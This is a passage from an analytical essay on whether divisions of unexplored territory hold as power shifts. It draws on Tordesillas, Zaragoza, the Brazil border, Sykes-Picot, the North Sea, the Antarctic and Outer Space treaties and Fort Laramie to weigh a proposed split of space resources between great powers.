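The leader would also have to want an enforcer. Once it was nearly sure of winning, it would not build one that guaranteed it only half, just as it would not sign an equal division. Even if a treaty signed years earlier promised equal shares, the leader could keep finding reasons to delay construction, or insist on different terms before it gave up any weapons.

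A working enforcer could protect a division from later shifts in power. The other devices could be relied on to do this only if the two sides merged completely or had AI systems able to defeat their own governments. But the original objection would still apply when the powers had to build the enforcer. Until AI was reliable enough, they would have to depend on balanced growth, inspections and the threat of retaliation, all of which fail if one side gets too far ahead. The division could survive a large shift in power only if the enforcer was ready before the shift happened.

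## What earlier divisions of unexplored territory show

No government has had an enforcer of that kind. But governments have often divided places before exploring or occupying them, and then had to deal with the results as their power changed. The evidence here comes from three such divisions and two agreements not to divide.

### A line through an unknown ocean

Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. On 7 June 1494, Castile and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which drew a line from pole to pole 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Castile would own what it found to the west and Portugal what it found to the east. Neither would send ships to explore or trade on the other's side, and each had to hand over any land it discovered there by accident.

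The forum post *Don't settle for less than 3 galaxies* uses this haste as a warning against dividing the future early, since Europeans didn't yet agree that Columbus had found a new continent. But the negotiators did try to allow for their ignorance. The treaty's text, translated in the document collection *The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803*, includes a rule for Castilian ships that might already have found land east of the line. Castile could keep any land they discovered by 20 June within 120 leagues east of the line, and Portugal would get anything they found farther east.

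They had less success locating the line. Each crown was to send ships within ten months, with some of its pilots and astrologers aboard the other's vessels. In April 1495 they postponed the voyage, arguing that it would be useless until somebody found land near the line. According to Davenport (1917), in *European Treaties bearing on the History of the United States*, they never carried out these plans.

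The treaty's other weakness was that it bound only two kings. Francis I of France supposedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that left the world to the Castilians and Portuguese. French captains traded regularly with Brazil before 1515 and had reached Sumatra by 1529. In 1559, French and Spanish negotiators apparently agreed orally that treaties would have no force west of the prime meridian or south of the Tropic of Cancer. According to Davenport, might made right in those waters.

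From 1555 the English claimed a right to visit any part of the Indies that Spain did not actually hold. The Dutch won much the same right in a 1609 truce with Spain. Both were willing to respect possession, but they did not recognize a title granted by a treaty they had not signed, even after a pope had confirmed it.

### Paying for islands nobody could locate

The Tordesillas line ran through the Atlantic, and the treaty did not define where the two halves met in Asia. This became important in 1512, when the Portuguese, sailing east, reached the Moluccas, a source of valuable spices in what is now Indonesia. Magellan's surviving ships reached the islands sailing west in 1521, and Spain claimed them too.

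In 1523 Charles V, who ruled Spain, argued that a state had to take possession of land to "find" it under the treaty, and that only Spain had done this in the Moluccas. He said Portugal could sue for the islands if it wanted them. He also rejected a Portuguese proposal that both sides keep their fleets away while experts located the line, because he thought this would harm the side already in possession.

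The two crowns did agree to a short pause the next year. Neither would send expeditions to the Moluccas before the end of May 1524, while astrologers, pilots and lawyers from both sides met on the border near Badajoz. Three of Spain's experts used Ptolemy's ancient geography to argue that the islands lay 32 degrees inside Spain's half, but they lie a few degrees inside Portugal's. Columbus's son Hernando complained that his colleagues were relying on a common mistake, since the treaty had never divided the whole world, let alone into equal halves. The conference failed, and Charles sent another fleet in 1525.

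Charles always needed money for his European wars, as Princeton University Library notes in its account of the dispute. In the Treaty of Zaragoza, signed on 22 April 1529, he sold Portugal his claim to the islands for 350,000 ducats and accepted a new line about 17 degrees east of them.

This treaty dealt with uncertain geography much better than the first. The parties agreed to mark the Moluccas on an official chart and to treat that position as correct even if it was wrong. Charles or his heirs could cancel the sale at any time by returning the money. But if they sent ships across the new line, or failed to stop their subjects from going, they would lose the right to buy the islands back. Portugal could therefore punish such a breach by keeping what it already held, without having to win a war.

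The penalty deterred Spain only where Portugal held the territory. The new line also put the Philippines on Portugal's side, but Spain began to colonise them in 1565 and kept them. Spain was evidently willing to lose its option on the Moluccas for a colony that Portugal could not take away.

### How settlement replaced the line in Brazil

In South America, Portugal crossed the Tordesillas line, which had given it only the eastern part of what is now Brazil. In *Repercusiones de la Unión Ibérica en los confines de la América Portuguesa*, Álvarez Iglesias (2014) describes how Spanish colonists concentrated on the regions with silver and left the interior largely open. Portuguese missionaries spread along the Amazon, while expeditions from São Paulo went inland to look for gold and enslave the people who lived there.

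From 1580 to 1640 Spain and Portugal had the same king, which made the border seem even less important. By 1640, about a quarter of the people in Buenos Aires were Portuguese. After the two crowns separated, Portugal wanted to keep trading there. In 1680 it founded Colônia do Sacramento across the River Plate from Buenos Aires, and the settlement became a centre for smuggling silver.

The Treaty of Madrid, signed on 13 January 1750, replaced the Tordesillas line. Portugal's negotiators relied on the Roman legal principle *uti possidetis* ("as you possess"). Furtado (2021), in *Portuguese America under Foreign Threat and the Creation of the Concept*, traces their strategy to the ambassador Luís da Cunha, who argued that a territory belonged to whoever had really colonised it. The treaty based the border first on rivers and mountains, then on existing possession. It also allowed Spain and Portugal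 to swap territory, and Portugal gave up Colônia do Sacramento for land that included seven Jesuit mission towns.

The Spanish officers Jorge Juan and Antonio de Ulloa objected that discovering or occupying land could not make a country its owner without a valid title. But Spain could not insist on the Treaty of Tordesillas in the Amazon without weakening its own position in the Philippines. Álvarez Iglesias explains that the obvious solution was for each side to forgive the other's breach. Portugal also brought a map that placed the interior of Brazil too far east, which made its gains look smaller than they were.

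In the preamble to the 1750 Treaty of Madrid, quoted in *Tratado de Madri de 1750 e sociedade de Cortes* (Giannattasio, 2023), Spain and Portugal blamed their long dispute on the failure to establish the true limits of each crown's lands. They intended the new border to be permanent, but they annulled the treaty in 1761. Marking the border had already led to a war with the Guaraní, many of whom lived in the towns that Spain had promised to Portugal. The annulment restored the old border in law, but the Portuguese stayed in the Amazon and built forts there.

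This history only partly supports the objection that the stronger side can always reopen a division. Spain was richer and more powerful for much of the period, yet it lost an enormous area to its weaker neighbour because it had too few settlers to fill the land and better uses for the ones it had. In space, self-copying machines would remove that limit.

### Mosul and the division of the Ottoman Empire

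In the Sykes-Picot agreement of May 1916, Britain and France divided much of the Ottoman Empire with Russia's consent. The territory was not unexplored, since people had lived there for thousands of years. But the allies had not conquered most of it, did not know whether they would win the war, and could only guess how much oil was there.

The agreement put Mosul, in what is now northern Iraq, in France's zone of influence. Britain accepted this partly because it wanted the French between its own territory and Russia's. That reason had disappeared by the end of 1918, because Russia had left the war after its revolution. Britain had also done most of the fighting in the region, and its troops occupied Mosul within days of the armistice with the Ottomans on 30 October.

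In December 1918, the French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, told his British counterpart, David Lloyd George, that Britain could have Mosul. They made no official record of the conversation, and their governments later argued about what France should get in return. In 1920 France received a quarter share in the region's oil. Drillers found the first huge field, near Kirkuk, in 1927.

British troops had also occupied Syria, most of which the agreement promised to France. Britain could have tried to keep it, but withdrew its forces in late 1919 and let the French take over. So Britain, which had the troops, changed the part of the division it cared about most and honoured much of the rest. France did not get Mosul, but its claim to the province still secured it a quarter of the oil.

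The people who lived in these lands had not agreed to the division. France had to send an army to remove the Arab government in Damascus in 1920. In southern Anatolia, which the agreement also gave to France, Turkish nationalists fought back, and the French agreed to leave in 1921.

### Oil under the North Sea

Britain and Norway divided the seabed between them on 10 March 1965 along the median line, on which every point is equally far from the two coasts. A huge gas field discovered in the Netherlands in 1959 had raised hopes of more offshore, but nobody had yet found a large oilfield under the North Sea.

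Britain accepted the median line as its seabed boundary with Norway in the North Sea, although it had about 15 times as many people as Norway and had nuclear weapons. It also had a legal argument for taking more than half. A 1958 convention had defined the continental shelf partly by a depth of 200 metres, so Britain could have argued that Norway's shelf ended at the deep trench along the Norwegian coast, but it chose not to. In 1969 the International Court of Justice remarked that the seabed beyond the trench was not physically adjacent to Norway, although the neighbouring states treated it as Norwegian up to the median line.

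Later that year, drillers found the giant Ekofisk oilfield on Norway's side, and Britain kept to the agreement. Some later discoveries lay across the line. The 1965 treaty already required the two governments to seek agreement on any shared deposit. In 1976 they signed a separate treaty for the Frigg gas field, found in 1971, which initially assigned about 61% of the gas to Norway.

Britain had clear reasons not to try to take Norway's oil. Both countries belonged to NATO, the companies drilling there needed secure licences, and Britain was finding plenty of oil on its own side. Attacking an ally would have done Britain far more harm than the oil was worth. The case shows that a division can survive the discovery that the territory is enormously valuable. It is much weaker evidence about whether a division can survive a shift in power, because Britain was by far the stronger side in 1965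 and remained so.

West Germany's experience in the same sea shows that courts can also change shares peacefully. Its coast curves inward, so median lines with Denmark and the Netherlands would have left it only a small area. West Germany refused them, and the International Court of Justice ruled in 1969 that it didn't have to accept them. Its neighbours then gave it more of the seabed in 1971.

### Freezing claims in Antarctica

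Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to do so.

The treaty left this dispute unresolved. Under Article IV, a state can sign without giving up its claim or recognising anyone else's, but no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force, including building research stations, can strengthen its claim. This removes the legal reward for occupation that Portugal relied on in Brazil, and a treaty for the pause could include the same rule.

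The treaty also bans military bases and lets the main parties inspect one another's stations. It has survived the collapse of the Soviet Union and the rise of China, which joined in 1983. When two members, Britain and Argentina, fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, both remained in the treaty and kept the fighting north of the area it covers.

Nobody has had much reason to break the Antarctic Treaty. Ice covers nearly all of the continent, and no company has found minerals there that would clearly repay the cost of mining them. When the parties negotiated rules for mining in the 1980s, Australia and France refused to ratify them, and in 1991 the parties banned mining instead. From 2048, any state with voting rights can ask for a conference to review the ban. If mining has become profitable by then, the old territorial claims will still exist, and states could fight over them.

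### Who may own the Moon

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes further and allows no national claims. Article I gives every state free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Article II bars national appropriation by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Portugal got most of Brazil through use and occupation.

The Outer Space Treaty bans national appropriation, so an agreement that gave half the Moon to the United States and half to China would be illegal under present law. The ban has no outer limit, so it also applies to Andromeda. More than 110 states belong to the treaty, and an agreement between two of them cannot cancel the others' right of access. The two could leave the treaty on a year's notice, but the remaining members would have no duty to recognise the division.

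Two powers could instead promise to stay out of each other's half without claiming to own either one. This would probably be lawful, since no state has to use its right to go everywhere. But other states would not have to stay out, which was also the main weakness of Tordesillas.

The law is much less clear about resources that someone has removed from the ground. *Star Wars* (2025), a report by Common Wealth, a British think tank that opposes private ownership in space, says that until recently governments understood the treaty to forbid every kind of appropriation. This probably overstates how settled the question was. The United States and the Soviet Union both treated the lunar samples they brought home as their own, and in 1993 Sotheby's auctioned some grains of lunar soil that a Soviet probe had collected.

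Several governments now clearly allow companies to own what they extract in space. In 2015, the US Congress passed a law to promote commercial recovery of space resources, while denying that the country was claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed with their own laws. In April 2020, President Trump signed an order stating that the United States does not regard space as a global commons.

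The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed that October, apply the same view to cooperation on the Moon and beyond. They state that extracting resources does not "inherently constitute national appropriation". They also provide for "safety zones" around activities such as mining, in which operators try to avoid interfering with one another. The zones are supposed to be temporary and to respect free access. Common Wealth describes them as zones of exclusion, and a mine that operated for a century could start to look like territory.

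The Accords are political commitments, not a binding treaty. More than fifty states have signed them, partly because the United States made signing a condition of joining its Artemis programme of Moon missions. China and Russia have not signed. The main alternative, the Moon Agreement of 1979, calls for an international regime to share the benefits of lunar resources among all countries. According to Common Wealth, only 17 states have ratified it, none of them a leading space power, and Saudi Arabia has withdrawn.

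Under current practice, dividing proceeds would be much easier to reconcile with the law than dividing territory. The United States and China could agree that each would get half of whatever anyone mined under their licences. But without such an agreement, the rule that miners own what they extract favours whoever gets there first. The rule also depends on a distinction between a celestial body and its resources, which makes sense for a mine on the Moon but not for a Dyson swarm. A company that took Mercury apart to build solar collectors could say it had never claimed the planet, even though it had used all of it and left nothing for others to visit.

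### Why some arrangements held

The cases differ most in what a government could gain by ignoring the arrangement and what it would have had to overcome.

| Arrangement | What a side could gain by ignoring it | Main obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tordesillas, in South America | Gold, trade and land | Few, since Spain had not settled the interior | Portugal kept most of what it had occupied |
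| Zaragoza, in the Philippines | A colony in Asia | Loss of the right to buy back the Moluccas | Spain kept the islands |
| Sykes-Picot, in Mosul | Oil and a safer border for Iraq | France's claim | Britain kept Mosul and France got a share of the oil |
| Sykes-Picot, in Syria | Less, from Britain's point of view | A quarrel with France and the cost of a garrison | Britain withdrew |
| North Sea | A great deal of oil | NATO, the courts and the need for investors | The division held |
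| Antarctic Treaty | Little so far | Inspections and the cost of working there | Claims remain frozen |
| Outer Space Treaty | Little so far | The cost of reaching and using celestial bodies | No state claims territory |

Titles alone did little to stop a state that wanted a place and could occupy it. Spain and Portugal each broke their agreements by occupying land assigned to the other, and Britain got France to amend theirs. But title still helped determine what the loser received. France, for example, got oil in return. A weaker power might likewise be able to trade its title to distant galaxies for something it could hold and defend, such as a guaranteed supply of the Sun's energy.

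Agreements not to divide territory have a better record than divisions, but this is weak evidence that leaving territory undivided is safer, because Antarctica and the Moon have been difficult and unprofitable to exploit. The North Sea is the only case in which a division survived once the resources proved very valuable, and there the parties were allies with a working legal system. A division of space would have to survive high stakes without such an alliance or legal system.

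Outsiders might be easier to exclude during a pause than they were in the sixteenth century. A French captain could sail to Brazil without asking Spain, and Spain could not watch every port. If everyone still lived on Earth and inspectors could watch every launch, the two great powers might keep others out of space until the pause ended. But they would be doing it by force, and the excluded states would have no more reason to accept the arrangement than Francis I did.

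### How far the cases can be trusted

A handful of well-known cases can't show how often divisions fail, especially when some of them are well known because they lasted. The Antarctic Treaty, the North Sea agreement and the Outer Space Treaty have lasted a combined total of about 190 years without collapsing. Even if each had faced a 1.6% risk of collapse every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of all three surviving this long. An agreement with that annual risk would have roughly one chance in ten million of lasting a thousand years. Their survival so far is therefore very weak evidence about whether a division would last through a pause of that length.

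No party in these cases could have overpowered all the others, either. Spain could not have conquered France, England and the Netherlands together, and Britain after the First World War was too exhausted to want a fight with France.

The treaties between the United States and Native American nations are a closer parallel to dividing cosmic resources. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States reserved the Black Hills of Dakota for the Sioux. An army expedition reported gold there in 1874, and in 1877 Congress took the land. The Sioux still had a title in American law, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation. They have refused the money and continue to ask for the land.
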